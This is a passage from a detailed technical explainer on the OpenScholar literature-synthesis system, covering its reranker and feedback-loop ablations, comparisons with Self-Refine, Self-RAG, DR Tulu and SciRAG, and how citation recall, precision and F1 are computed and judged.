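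How often this happens depends on how spread out the relevance scores are. The adapted code adds the bonus to the reranker's raw score, which has no fixed range. If the relevance scores in the example were ten times as large, a bonus of at most 1 would change nothing. If they all lay between 0 and 1, the bonus could outweigh almost any difference in relevance.

Both rules are optional settings in the released code. The authors' command for the full system turns on both, as well as a setting that adds the paper's abstract to the reranker's input. In the Hugging Face adaptation, the abstract goes between the title and the passage. This gives the reranker more context, but the combined text may be too long for it. Nogueira and Cho cut off their input at 512 tokens. At the usual ratio of tokens to words, an abstract of 190 words and a passage of 250 words come to nearly 600 tokens, even before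 the title and question. If OpenScholar's reranker has a similar limit, it sometimes scores a passage with the end cut off.

### What the reranker contributes

To find out how much each part of the system matters, Asai and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time and leaves the others in place. They used the 100 computer science questions for which experts had listed the points that a good answer should contain. In separate runs, they left out the reranker, the self-feedback and the final citation check. For OS-8B, they also replaced the specially trained generator with the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. The results without the reranker were as follows:

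| Version | Correctness, full system | Correctness, no reranker | Citation F1, full system | Citation F1, no reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-8B | 51.3 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 28.2 |
| OS-GPT4o | 57.7 | 52.4 | 39.5 | 22.9 |

Citation F1 fell by about two fifths in both versions (19.7 and 16.6 points), more than when the team removed any other component. Correctness fell much less, especially for OS-8B, where it dropped 1.7 points. With 100 questions and some randomness in the generator's word choice, a difference that small could be chance, but the drops in citation F1 are too large for that.

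The two scores probably change so differently because a language model has learned enough computer science in training to cover many of the experts' points, even if the passages are poor. GPT-4o scored 45.0 for correctness without any search. A good citation F1, however, requires passages that support what the generator writes. If the passages are only loosely related to the question, the generator has to cite them for claims they do not support or leave the claims uncited.

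Revising the draft and checking its citations do not make up for poor passages. OS-GPT4o without the reranker still did both, but it scored no higher for correctness than standard RAG with GPT-4o, which also lacks a reranker. Both scored 52.4. Its citation F1 was 8 points below standard RAG's 31.1. One possible explanation is that the revision step brings in more passages, which are also unranked in this test.

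The difference may come from newer papers and the citation bonus as well as from better ranking. According to the notes that Asai and colleagues published with their code, the program takes the first passages in its input file when the reranker is off. The notes list the search of the store first and the live searches second. If the file lists the candidates in that order, the first ten all come from the store. Switching off the reranker would then also exclude every paper from the live searches, including all those published after January 2023. In the Hugging Face adaptation, running without the reranker also removes the citation bonus.

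The ablation also never removes just one of the three search sources (the store, Semantic Scholar and the web search), so readers can't tell from the scores which source supplies the useful passages. This is a significant gap for anyone building a similar system, because the store takes hundreds of gigabytes of memory, while the live searches need only an internet connection and access to two services. If the live searches alone gave nearly the same scores, few people would bother to run the store.

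### How many passages the generator should get

A larger set of passages is more likely to include the needed evidence, but it also contains more irrelevant text. Asai and colleagues usually used 10 passages and also tested 5, 15, 20 and 25 on the computer science questions.

The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gave more correct answers with ten passages than with five. Beyond ten, both its correctness and its citation F1 got worse, and citation F1 eventually fell to about 10. Even 25 passages, about 6,250 words, fit easily within the model's 128,000-token limit, but it apparently couldn't make good use of that much text. With more passages, a small model has more chances to attach a claim to the wrong one.

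The trained model in OS-8B maintained its performance with up to 20 passages, and Llama 3.1 70B was also less sensitive to the number. Citation F1 declined somewhat for both but stayed around 40. The trained model has the same number of parameters as the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference must come from the training. The best number of passages therefore depends on the generator, and ten is a cautious choice that even a small model without that training can handle. Stronger models from 2026 might well benefit from more, but the test did not include them.

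The number of candidates reranked seems to matter less. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that matches claims on social media to scientific publications, also with a bi-encoder followed by a cross-encoder. Its developers reranked the top 20, 30, 50, 70 or 100 candidates and kept the best five. The differences were small, and 50 candidates worked best. This suggests OpenScholar would gain little by taking more than 100 passages from the store. The evidence is indirect, though, because a claim on social media usually refers to one publication, while the answer to a research question may draw on many.

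### Missing original papers and newer work

Scientists who evaluated OpenScholar's answers found that it did not always cite the most representative papers. Asai gave two examples in the 2024 announcement. One answer, about robot motion planning, included the claim that most of the computing time goes into edge evaluation, which checks whether a robot can move from one position to another without a collision, but did not cite the paper that first made this point. Another answer, about large foundation models in robotics, cited a paper with a model of 307 million parameters. The largest such model at the time, RT-2, had 55 billion.

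An expert in photonics had a similar complaint about OS-GPT4o's answer on how to cool levitated nanoparticles. The answer cited theoretical papers when it introduced experimental techniques, and some of its sources were not the most representative in the field. The expert still preferred it to another scientist's answer because it gave more detail. An answer can still be useful when its papers are poorly chosen, but a reader who copies its references into a literature review will credit the wrong people.

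OpenScholar's search method makes such errors likely. The retriever and the reranker both score how well a passage fits the wording of a question, without accounting for the paper's role in its field. The original paper on a method often lacks the method's later name. A later paper may use that name, explain the method and compare it with its rivals, all in one paragraph, which then fits the question better. The original may also be behind a paywall, so OpenScholar has at most its abstract.

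Citation counts can partly correct this, since the original paper on a successful method usually has far more citations than a paper that merely mentions it. The citation bonus helps only if the original is already among the candidates. The Semantic Scholar search takes the most cited papers for each set of keywords, so it can add the original if that paper's record matches the keywords.

Citation counts also favour older papers, which have had more time to collect citations, even when a newer paper is better. This can exclude new work from the Semantic Scholar search altogether. If the keywords match thousands of papers, a recent one has little chance of being among the ten most cited. The bonus is milder, but it compares all candidates with the most cited one regardless of age. In a fast-moving field, both rules favour papers that specialists may regard as out of date.

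It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. The experts noted that OpenScholar's suggested papers were occasionally outdated, which is consistent with the effect, but the old store used in the tests could also have caused this. A search of the newer store returned many papers from 2023 and 2024, but that comparison covered only the retriever's results, before reranking. A direct test would compare the publication years of the final passages with and without the citation rules.

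One simple remedy would be to divide each citation count by the paper's age, so that a new paper with rapidly growing influence could rank alongside an old one. Another would be to take five papers sorted by citation count and five sorted by publication date, since Semantic Scholar's bulk search can sort by either, according to a poster by Ai2. This would bring in some poor-quality new papers, but the reranker could remove those that are off topic.

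Asai and colleagues suggest using publication dates and citation networks, which record the citations between papers. The networks could especially help find original papers. If several retrieved passages come from papers that all cite the same earlier one, that earlier paper is a strong candidate even if its own text fits the question poorly.

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built on this idea in *SciRAG*, criticizing earlier retrieval-augmented systems for often overlooking the links between papers. SciRAG splits a complex question into a tree of smaller ones, searches for papers on each, and then follows citations from those papers to others. A language model reranks the papers by what each contributes and how they relate to one another, instead of scoring each passage on its own. Yale NLP reports on the *SciRAG* code page that the system gives better answers than existing systems on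 several sets of questions, including parts of ScholarQABench. SciRAG also plans its answers around an outline, so these results do not prove that following citations solves the problem of missing originals.

SciRAG still depends on the methods described here for its initial search of the 45 million papers. Its developers recommend OpenScholar's retriever for this step and advise users to run it separately because it needs so much computing power.

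## Drafting and revising the answer

Standard RAG produces a single draft, which often makes claims that no passage supports and omits material that the first search missed. To avoid these faults, Asai and colleagues had OpenScholar's generator repeatedly write feedback on its draft and revise it.

### The loop step by step

If x is the question and **P** is the set of selected passages, the procedure is as follows:

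1. The generator writes a first draft, y₀, from x and **P**. Numbered markers in the text point to the passages it cites.
2. The generator reads y₀ and writes a list of up to three criticisms, f₁ to f_T.
3. For each criticism that points out missing content, the generator also writes a search query.
4. Take the next criticism on the list, f_k, starting with f₁.
5. If f_k has a query, search with it and add the new passages to **P**.
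6. The generator writes a revised draft, y_k, from the previous draft, f_k and **P**.
7. If any criticisms remain, return to step 4. Otherwise stop, and send the last draft, y_T, to the final citation check.

The generator writes all its criticisms in step 2, so they all concern the first draft, even though it uses the second criticism to revise y₁ and the third to revise y₂. Asai and colleagues chose this design because writing new criticisms after every revision would add delay. They also found that the criticisms of a draft usually address different aspects of it, so the generator can work through them in order. With three criticisms, the generator runs five times: once for the draft, once for the criticisms and three times for the revisions. Writing a new criticism before each revision would take seven runs.

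The design works less well if the criticisms affect one another. Suppose the question is how to correct for motion in brain scans. The first criticism is that the methods should be grouped by whether they work during the scan or afterwards, and the second is that the paragraph on cameras needs more detail. The first revision may remove that paragraph. OpenScholar also never criticizes material that a revision adds, and it can't follow up on what a new search finds. For example, if a search for one method turns up a better one, it can't search for more papers about the better method.

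The loop takes longer than a single draft. On the questions with expert answers, OS-GPT4o took 1.5 minutes per answer on average, compared with 0.5 minutes for GPT-4o without search. On the computer science questions, OS-GPT4o cost about 5 cents per question, while standard RAG with the same model cost 1 cent. The loop probably accounts for most of the extra cost, because the reranker is small and the citation check adds only one step.

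### How a criticism leads to a new search

In an example from Asai and colleagues, the draft reports results only for question-answering tasks, and the criticism is that it should include results from other types of task. If the user had asked how much retrieval improves the performance of language models, all ten of the original passages could easily have come from papers about question answering, because it is a standard test for this technique. The draft might be accurate and well cited, but a reader could wrongly conclude that retrieval helps only with question answering.

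The generator then writes a query, such as "retrieval-augmented language models summarization fact-checking results", which OpenScholar handles the same way as the original question. Because the query names other tasks, its embedding is closer to passages about them than the original question's was. These passages also no longer compete with the best question-answering passages for a place in the top ten. The original passages stay in **P**, so the citations in the draft remain valid. The generator can add a paragraph on summarization and fact-checking that cites the new passages.

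Without the search, the generator would have to address this criticism by adding results that appear in none of its passages. It could get them only from its parametric memory, where the risk of fabrication is high. Other criticisms need no search. For example, if the criticism is that the draft describes six papers one after another without comparing them, the generator already has the material for a comparison.

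### What OpenScholar takes from Self-Refine

The cycle of drafting, criticizing and revising follows a method that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, tested on seven tasks, from writing dialogue to speeding up computer code. One language model does all three jobs without any additional training. If M is the model, p_fb and p_refine are its instructions, and ‖ joins texts together, each round consists of two steps:

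fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)

In Self-Refine, each criticism, fb_t, concerns the latest draft, y_t. The model's input for each revision also includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms, which helps it avoid repeating mistakes. The cycle ends when the model indicates that the text needs no more work, or after four rounds. OpenScholar also uses a single model and written criticisms, but it writes all the criticisms at the start and adds searches.

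Self-Refine improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied greatly between tasks. In one task, the model had to write a sentence using as many as 30 given concepts, and GPT-4's score rose from 15.0 to 45.0. In mathematics, it rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain in mathematics to the models often missing their own errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain in mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source indicated whether the model's answer was wrong.

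OpenScholar's self-feedback is probably better suited to improving an answer's coverage and organization than to finding factual errors, because a missing concept is easier to spot than a wrong step in a plausible argument. The generator can detect that a draft covers only one type of task, but if it misinterpreted a passage while drafting, it may well repeat the mistake when it reviews the draft.

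Specific criticism also tends to help more than generic criticism. Madaan and colleagues compared specific criticisms with generic ones such as "Improve the efficiency of the code". When asked to rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticisms, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. The differences were much smaller for code, where the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

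### How free-text criticism differs from Self-RAG's fixed signals

Self-Refine works only with what the model already has. Akari Asai had earlier worked on a system in which a model's assessment of its own text also controls the search. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to produce four types of signal along with its text:

| What the signal assesses | Possible values |
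|---|---|
| Whether to search for passages now | yes, no, continue |
| Whether a passage is relevant to the question | relevant, irrelevant |
| Whether the passage supports what the model has written | fully, partially, not at all |
| How useful the response is | 1 to 5 |

Self-RAG works through an answer in segments, each one sentence long in the experiments. Before each segment, the model signals whether it needs a search. If so, it writes a separate candidate sentence for each passage found and assesses it with the other three signals. The score of a candidate y_t based on passage d is

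f(y_t, d) = p(y_t | x, d, y_{<t}) + Σ_G w_G s_G

The first term is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, given the question, the passage and the text so far. For each type of assessment G, s_G is the probability of the best value divided by the sum of the probabilities of all its values, and w_G is a weight. If the model assigns "fully" a probability of 0.6, "partially" 0.3 and "not at all" 0.1, then s_G for support is 0.6. A user who cares most about accurate citations can raise the weight for support without retraining the model.

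To teach the generator these signals, the team had GPT-4 label 4,000 to 20,000 examples of each type and trained a second model on the labels. The second model then added the signals to the generator's training texts. OpenScholar's free-text criticisms need no such preparation, so the loop also works with a model like GPT-4o, whose parameters are not public.

The main advantage of free-text feedback is that it can describe what is wrong. Self-RAG can rate a response 3 out of 5 for usefulness, but it has no way to indicate that the response "covers only question answering" or "should compare the methods". It also assesses one sentence and one passage at a time, which suits a factual question better than a synthesis of ten papers.

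The fixed signals also have advantages. A program can compare them, apply a threshold to them, or use them to choose the best of several candidates. A written criticism gives OpenScholar no number for judging whether the revised draft is better than the previous one. The Self-RAG paper also criticized methods such as Self-Refine for being slow, and OpenScholar reduces this problem by writing its criticisms only once.

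### What happens without feedback

In their ablation on the 100 computer science questions, Asai and colleagues also left out the feedback:

| Version | Correctness, full system | Correctness, no feedback | Citation F1, full system | Citation F1, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-GPT4o | 57.7 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 31.0 |
| OS-8B | 51.3 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 50.2 |

With GPT-4o as the generator, the feedback loop adds 2.6 points to correctness and 8.5 to citation F1. With the team's own small model, OS-8B, it lowers citation F1 by 2.3 points and changes correctness by only 0.2 points, which is too little to be meaningful. The preprint's main results list a correctness score of 51.1 for the full OS-8B, the same as the ablation's score without feedback. On these questions, someone running OS-8B could skip the loop and save time without a measurable loss of quality.

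Asai and colleagues conclude that more powerful models benefit more from self-feedback. In the expert evaluation, they also observed that GPT-4o incorporates feedback more effectively than the 8B model. However, OS-8B also differs from GPT-4o in its training. The team trained it partly on final answers from this same loop to help it write better answers without revision, so its first drafts may already have much of what feedback would add. Testing the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B or OS-70B, neither of which had this training, would help separate the two explanations, but the published ablation includes neither model.

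The ablation also can't separate the effect of revising from that of searching again, because without criticisms there are no new queries. GPT-4o might gain mostly from the additional passages, which would give it better sources to cite. Testing a version that revises the draft without searching again would separate the two effects.

The components also seem to depend on one another. Without feedback, OS-GPT4o still has the reranker and the citation check, but its citation F1 is 31.0, about the same as standard RAG with GPT-4o (31.1). The 8.5-point gain from feedback was therefore measured in a system that already had the other components, and feedback might add a different amount to standard RAG.

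### When revision makes an answer worse

While generating training data, Asai and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B compare the first and final drafts of each answer. It rated the first draft higher about 20% of the time, which they attribute to over-editing and to redundancy that built up over several revisions. The true share could be higher or lower, because the same model wrote, revised and judged the drafts. Language models also tend to rate longer answers higher, so human readers might prefer the first draft more often.

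The procedure risks over-editing because the generator rewrites the whole answer even when a criticism concerns a single paragraph. Each rewrite can drop a caveat or move a citation to the wrong sentence. The generator can also make the answer redundant by adding a paragraph in response to a criticism without removing the sentences that the new paragraph repeats.

Additional passages may also be a problem for a small generator. If each search added ten, an answer with three new searches would draw on 40 passages, twice the 20 that OS-8B's generator handled well. This might explain why OS-8B's citation F1 is slightly lower with feedback, although a difference of 2.3 points on 100 questions could also be due to chance.

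For the training data, the team kept whichever draft the judge preferred. The loop that answers users' questions doesn't compare drafts and always continues with the last revision. Adding the comparison would take one more run of the generator and might avoid some revisions that make answers worse. Madaan and colleagues used a similar safeguard when they found that a revision could improve one quality of a text and harm another. Their model scored each quality numerically, and the scores guided the choice of output.

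Revision can also go wrong when the feedback comes from a user instead of the model itself. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) examines research agents that revise their reports one or more times in response to a user's comments, and concludes that they do this unreliably.

### DR Tulu: learning when to search

OpenScholar's developers decided in advance when the system drafts, criticizes and searches. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to make most of these choices itself. At each step, the model writes out its reasoning, uses a search tool or writes the answer with a source for each claim. The tools are a web search, a web page reader and Semantic Scholar's full-text search. The model receives the results of each search before choosing the next step, so it can follow up on a method it has just found. It can use the tools at most ten times,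 and the process ends when it writes the answer.

DR Tulu does most of its checking before it writes, whereas OpenScholar drafts an answer and then looks for gaps in it. DR Tulu can't over-edit a finished answer, but it also has no separate stage for correcting one.

The team began with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it on 16,000 examples in which GPT-5 carried out searches and answered questions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out different answers and learns from their scores. For each question, it wrote several answers, and a second model compared them and wrote criteria for judging them. An answer's score was

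S(x, y) = Σ_k w_k J(r_k, y) / Σ_{w_k>0} w_k

Here r_k is a criterion, w_k is its weight, and J is a third model's score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well the answer meets it. Criteria for undesirable behaviour have negative weights. Suppose an answer fully meets a criterion with weight 2, half meets one with weight 1, and copies its sources word for word, which has weight −1. Its score is (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 0.5. The criteria changed during training as the model found new information or developed new undesirable behaviours. The criteria resemble OpenScholar's written criticisms, but the model learns from them in training and can answer users without them.

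Shao and colleagues tested the system on four sets of questions that require long answers. One set is a successor to OpenScholar's computer science questions, so its scores are not comparable with those in the ablation.

| System | Language model | Scientific literature questions | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 36.5 |
| DR Tulu's tools, no training | Qwen3-8B | 57.2 | 31.9 |
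| DR Tulu after the GPT-5 examples | Qwen3-8B | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu, fully trained | Qwen3-8B | 88.3 | 65.6 |
| ScholarQA | Claude Sonnet | 87.7 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | OpenAI model | 79.6 | 64.9 |

When Qwen3-8B, a small model, chose its own searches without training, it scored higher than standard RAG on the scientific questions but lower on the other three sets and on average. Training raised its score on the scientific questions by 31 points. Some of the training questions came from OpenScholar's users, which may have helped, although Shao and colleagues say the training and test questions are partly different in kind.

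ScholarQA, OpenScholar's successor, follows a fixed sequence of steps and came within 0.6 points of DR Tulu on the scientific questions. So for literature synthesis, a fixed procedure with a strong language model can work about as well as a small model that has learned when to search. The two systems differ mainly in price, with ScholarQA costing about $1.30 per question and DR Tulu $0.0018. Most of the gap presumably comes from ScholarQA's use of Claude Sonnet rather than from its fixed steps.

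DR Tulu had a clearer advantage on health questions, scoring 52.8 to ScholarQA's 32.0. Shao and colleagues note that systems with fixed steps often answer simple factual questions with a full report. OpenScholar's loop has a similar weakness, since it prompts the model for criticisms however simple the question is.

### SciRAG: searching until the gaps are filled

SciRAG, the system that follows citations between papers, is closer to OpenScholar. It uses GPT-4o without further training and searches OpenScholar's paper store. Ding and colleagues argue that systems that run a single sequence of searches cover complex questions incompletely. In SciRAG, the model first outlines what the answer should contain, then writes a draft and lists what it lacks compared with the outline. If nothing is missing, the model stops. Otherwise, it writes as few new queries as possible. Each query starts its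 own branch of searching and can lead to further queries. The model then combines the findings into one answer, working up from the deepest branches.

Ding and colleagues report that SciRAG scored 69.0 for correctness on the 100 computer science questions, compared with 57.7 for OS-GPT4o. SciRAG also scored higher on the other four sets that measure correctness. However, its citation F1 was lower on six of seven sets, including the computer science questions, where it scored 34.0 and OS-GPT4o scored 39.5. SciRAG cost 16 cents per question, compared with 12 cents for OS-GPT4o. Ding and colleagues' cost figure for OS-GPT4o is more than twice the one in OpenScholar's preprint.

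The SciRAG paper attributes SciRAG's lower citation scores partly to special training for OS-GPT4o, but this can't be right, because OS-GPT4o uses GPT-4o as OpenAI provides it. The paper's other explanation, that SciRAG writes more sentences that summarize several papers without citing any, is more plausible. Three language models checked such sentences in 100 answers and rated only 5% to 7% of them as unsupported.

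The gain in correctness has possible causes besides better searching. OS-GPT4o's scores are identical to those in the preprint, which used the older store, while SciRAG searched the newer one. SciRAG's outline may also suit the scoring, because the sample outline in its instructions begins with why the topic matters and ends with limitations and challenges. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' scoring lists often include background and challenges, even where the question doesn't strictly require them.

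SciRAG's own ablation also suggests that the outline matters. Removing it lowered correctness on the computer science questions from 69.0 to 52.1, the largest drop for any component. The system scored 59.1 when restricted to searching in sequence and 58.2 when restricted to searching in parallel.

Three human annotators compared answers to 30 of the questions. They rated SciRAG higher than OpenScholar for coverage (4.00 out of 5 versus 3.51) but lower for relevance (3.49 versus 3.63). The added background in SciRAG's answers probably explains the lower relevance score.

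Ding and colleagues also varied how many levels of follow-up searches SciRAG could make. On four sets of questions, quality peaked at one or two levels and then declined, probably because later searches brought in loosely related papers. On yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, for example, the score rose from 76.2 without follow-up searches to 84.1 with two levels, and fell with three or four. OpenScholar's new searches all respond to the first draft, so they correspond to a single level. A second level might help with some questions, but there seems to be little reason to go much deeper.

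## Attaching citations and checking that they support the text

Starting with its first draft, the generator puts a passage's number after each statement that draws on that passage. For example, if passage 3 describes a camera that follows a child's head during a brain scan, the generator can summarize the method and add [3]. Ordinary software can then use the paper's title to turn the number into a reference. The number also identifies a single passage, which a reader can check much faster than a whole paper.

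### The final citation check

Each revision rewrites the whole answer and may add sentences without citations. After the last revision, the generator therefore checks the answer for scientific claims that need justification, which Asai and colleagues call citation-worthy statements. If such a claim has no proper citation, the generator looks for a supporting passage and inserts its number.

If a claim remains unsupported, OpenScholar leaves it in the answer without a citation. Deleting such claims would also remove true background statements that the search did not cover, and could leave gaps in an argument. However, readers have to notice the missing citations themselves.

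The check is optional in the released code. A copy of the code's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists it as a separate setting, and an example command for GPT-4o leaves it off.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) found in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* that adding citations to finished text is a weak method on its own. They had ChatGPT answer factual questions from memory, then attached to each sentence the closest match among 100 retrieved passages. The attached passages fully supported only 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT was given five passages to use while writing. The two methods' answers were almost equally correct. Many of the sentences written from memory were true but did not resemble any of the passages.

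OpenScholar's check is easier because the generator wrote most of the answer from the retrieved passages, which it can use again when it looks for a source. Sentences written from memory carry the greatest risk of being matched to a passage that is on the same subject but doesn't support the claim. The added citation then gives readers less reason to doubt the claim.

### Existence, relevance and support

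A citation is useful only if the paper exists, is relevant to the question, and supports the sentence that cites it. Suppose an answer includes the claim that camera tracking makes sedation unnecessary for children, and cites a passage reporting that camera tracking sharpened the images of sedated children. The paper is real and relevant, but it doesn't support the claim.

Retrieval largely secures only the first condition. The reranker makes relevance likely, but support depends on what the generator writes. (Even a supported sentence may be false, of course, if the paper is wrong.)

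The first condition has an exception, because the generator sometimes cites papers from memory. One answer that Asai linked to in the 2024 announcement cites "Si et al.", although the search had not found that paper. A numbered citation can only refer to a supplied passage, but the generator can write any surname in the running text. It might also take such a name from a passage that discusses other people's work. The team's count of zero nonexistent papers for OS-8B presumably covers only references tied to passages.

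In the public demo, a citation's lack of a link is a helpful sign that it came from the model's memory, but this sign is easily lost when someone copies the text into a document.

### Citation recall and precision

ScholarQABench measures the third condition, support, with definitions from Gao and colleagues. Let s be a sentence and C the set of passages it cites. The function φ(text, s) is 1 if the text fully supports s, and 0 otherwise. The recall of a sentence is

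recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

To compute φ(C, s), the judge reads all the cited passages joined together. An answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences.

Precision applies to each citation separately. A citation c is irrelevant if it meets both of these conditions:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation is irrelevant if it does not support its sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it. A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0. The citation precision of an answer is the average over all its citations.

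If two passages each fully support a sentence, the definition counts both as precise. Gao and colleagues allowed this redundancy because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

They report the two scores separately. Later work, including *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) and ScholarQABench, also combines precision P and recall R into citation F1:

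F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Asai and colleagues compute the scores sentence by sentence and skip anything shorter than 50 characters, since such fragments are often headings.

Here is an invented answer of three sentences about motion in brain scans, with letters for the passages:

| Sentence | Passages cited | What they report | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera tracking reduces motion blur in adults and children. | A, B | A: the effect in adults; B: the effect in children | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
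| Navigator scans, which measure the head's position between images, also reduce it. | C, D | C: the whole claim; D: only the scanner's settings | 1 | C: 1, D: 0 |
| Both methods work without sedation, even in children under the age of six. | none | – | 0 | – |

Neither A nor B supports the first sentence alone, but removing either would leave part of it unsupported, so both are precise. D contributes nothing that C doesn't already provide. Two of the three sentences have support, so recall is 66.7%. Three of the four citations are precise, so precision is 75%. The F1 is

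2 × 0.75 × 0.667 / (0.75 + 0.667) = 0.706

or 70.6 on the scale of 0 to 100 used for ScholarQABench.

If B and C also mention that the methods worked in five-year-olds without sedation, and the final check adds both to the third sentence, recall rises to 100%, precision to 83.3% and F1 to 90.9. If it adds D instead, recall stays the same, precision falls to 60% and F1 drops to 63.2. Adding citations therefore raises F1 only if they are mostly right. Deleting the third sentence would raise F1 to 85.7, but the reader would lose a true and useful statement.

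### What the final check contributes

In the ablation on the 100 computer science questions, Asai and colleagues also ran OpenScholar without the final check. Citation F1 fell from 47.9 to 44.0 for OS-8B and from 39.5 to 30.6 for OS-GPT4o. By the reasoning above, most of the inserted citations must have been good, at least according to the automatic judge. Correctness fell by about two points in both versions, perhaps because its score for these questions gives some credit for citations.

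OS-GPT4o probably gains more because it leaves more statements uncited. On the questions with expert answers, it cited 9.8 papers in an average of 716 words, while OS-8B cited 21.6 papers in 579 words. OS-8B may cite more densely because its training data included finished answers.

The published ablation gives only F1 for each version, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from recall and how much from precision. It also doesn't show how many of the inserted citations a human reader would accept.

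Another way to improve citations is to write several answers and keep the one whose citations support it best. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and selected the one with the highest automatic recall score. In a sample that people also checked, the automatic score rose from 75.3 to 83.9, but the human score rose only from 74.7 to 79.3. About half the apparent gain came from selecting answers that the automatic scorer happened to overrate. OpenScholar avoids this particular problem because a different model scores its citations.

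### The automatic judge

Checking thousands of citations by hand would be slow and expensive, so a language model plays the role of φ. Gao and colleagues used a model called TRUE. Asai and colleagues used a version of AttrScore, which Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, developed to sort citations into three classes:

- Attributable: the source fully supports the claim.
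- Extrapolatory: the source doesn't contain enough information to support the claim.
- Contradictory: the claim conflicts with the source.

In one of their examples, a search engine gave Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31%, but the page it cited contradicted this, giving 3.81%. If the claim were about petrol prices in California, a cited page that discussed petrol prices but lacked California's figure would be extrapolatory. The distinction helps identify what went wrong, but citation recall and precision use yes-or-no judgments, so both kinds of error presumably count as no.

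Yue and colleagues trained AttrScore on data from question answering, fact-checking, summarization and tests of whether one sentence follows from another. They made artificial contradictions by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, and artificial extrapolations by pairing a question with a related document that doesn't contain the answer. Some of the data is scientific, but most is general.

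AttrScore's main weaknesses matter for science. Yue and colleagues found that automatic judges tended to miss details of context, disregard numbers and fail at simple calculations. A judge has to do arithmetic, for example, to recognize that a passage reporting a drop in error from 5 to 3 millimetres supports an answer's claim that a method cut the error by 40%.

The way ScholarQABench uses AttrScore may cause further errors. Yue and colleagues designed AttrScore to check each claim against one source, but citation recall requires judging several passages together. *ALiiCE* (2024) warns that joined passages can exceed the length a judge can process, causing it to miss some of the evidence. OpenScholar's passages are 250 words long, compared with 100 words in Gao and colleagues' work.

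The error rates of such judges are known mainly from tests on other material. Gao and colleagues compared TRUE with human annotators on general-knowledge questions. TRUE matched the annotators on 85.1% of the recall decisions and 77.6% of the precision decisions. The annotators accepted about a third of the citations that TRUE marked as irrelevant.

AttrScore may not be the best choice either. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) compares it with TRUE and a third judge, MiniCheck, on three datasets with human labels. MiniCheck did best on the dataset of questions about research papers, which is the closest to OpenScholar's material, and TRUE did best on the other two datasets.

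### The comparison with human experts

Asai and colleagues write in their abstract that OpenScholar's citation accuracy is "on par with human experts". The University of Washington and Nature Asia made similar statements about the published version in 2026. In the preprint, the claim rests on 108 questions for which scientists had written answers with citations. The team scored these answers in the same way as those of the AI systems, including PaperQA2, another system for reviewing literature, which they ran with GPT-4o. The F1 values below follow from the average precision and recall:

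| Answers by | Words | Papers cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 290 | 6.0 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| OS-8B | 579 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| OS-GPT4o | 716 | 9.8 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 37.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 167 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 42.2 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o without search | 281 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

OS-8B and the experts both have an F1 of about 43. OS-GPT4o scored about five points lower, even though the evaluators liked its answers better. PaperQA2 scored higher than the experts, but its answers are short and cite only about three papers.

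The scoring is strict in several ways that have little to do with wrong citations, so an F1 of 43 does not mean that 57% of the citations are wrong. F1 is also not a percentage of anything.

Sentences without their own citation probably affect recall the most. Scientists often cite a paper once, then explain what it did over two or three sentences. Asai and colleagues note that citations in adjacent sentences often support a sentence that has none, so their scores may underestimate the true accuracy.

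An expert's answer in the preprint, about cooling levitated nanoparticles, illustrates the effect. It has 13 sentences, and six contain citations. The other seven introduce the subject or explain how a method works, such as how measuring a particle's position lets researchers slow it down. If all 13 sentences count, the answer's recall can't exceed 46%, even if every citation is perfect. The experts' average recall was 41.5%, not far below that limit.

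Under the precision measure, all of a sentence's citations score zero if any part of the sentence lacks support. Suppose the first sentence in the invented example also claimed that cameras are cheaper than sedation, which neither A nor B mentions. Both citations would drop from 1 to 0, although A would still support the part about adults and B the part about children.

A citation can also score zero because it supports only part of a sentence that another citation fully supports. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method wrongly penalizes such citations, and explain that no existing model could reliably recognize partial support. *ALiiCE* gives an example of a citation that supports one claim in such a sentence. The method treats it as redundant, though a reader would probably welcome the second source.

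These rules make a large difference to the scores. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same answers with Gao and colleagues' method and with another method. In one set of tests, GPT-3.5's precision was 39.5% with the first method and 72.3% with the second, while Llama 3 8B's was 55.4% and 76.9%.

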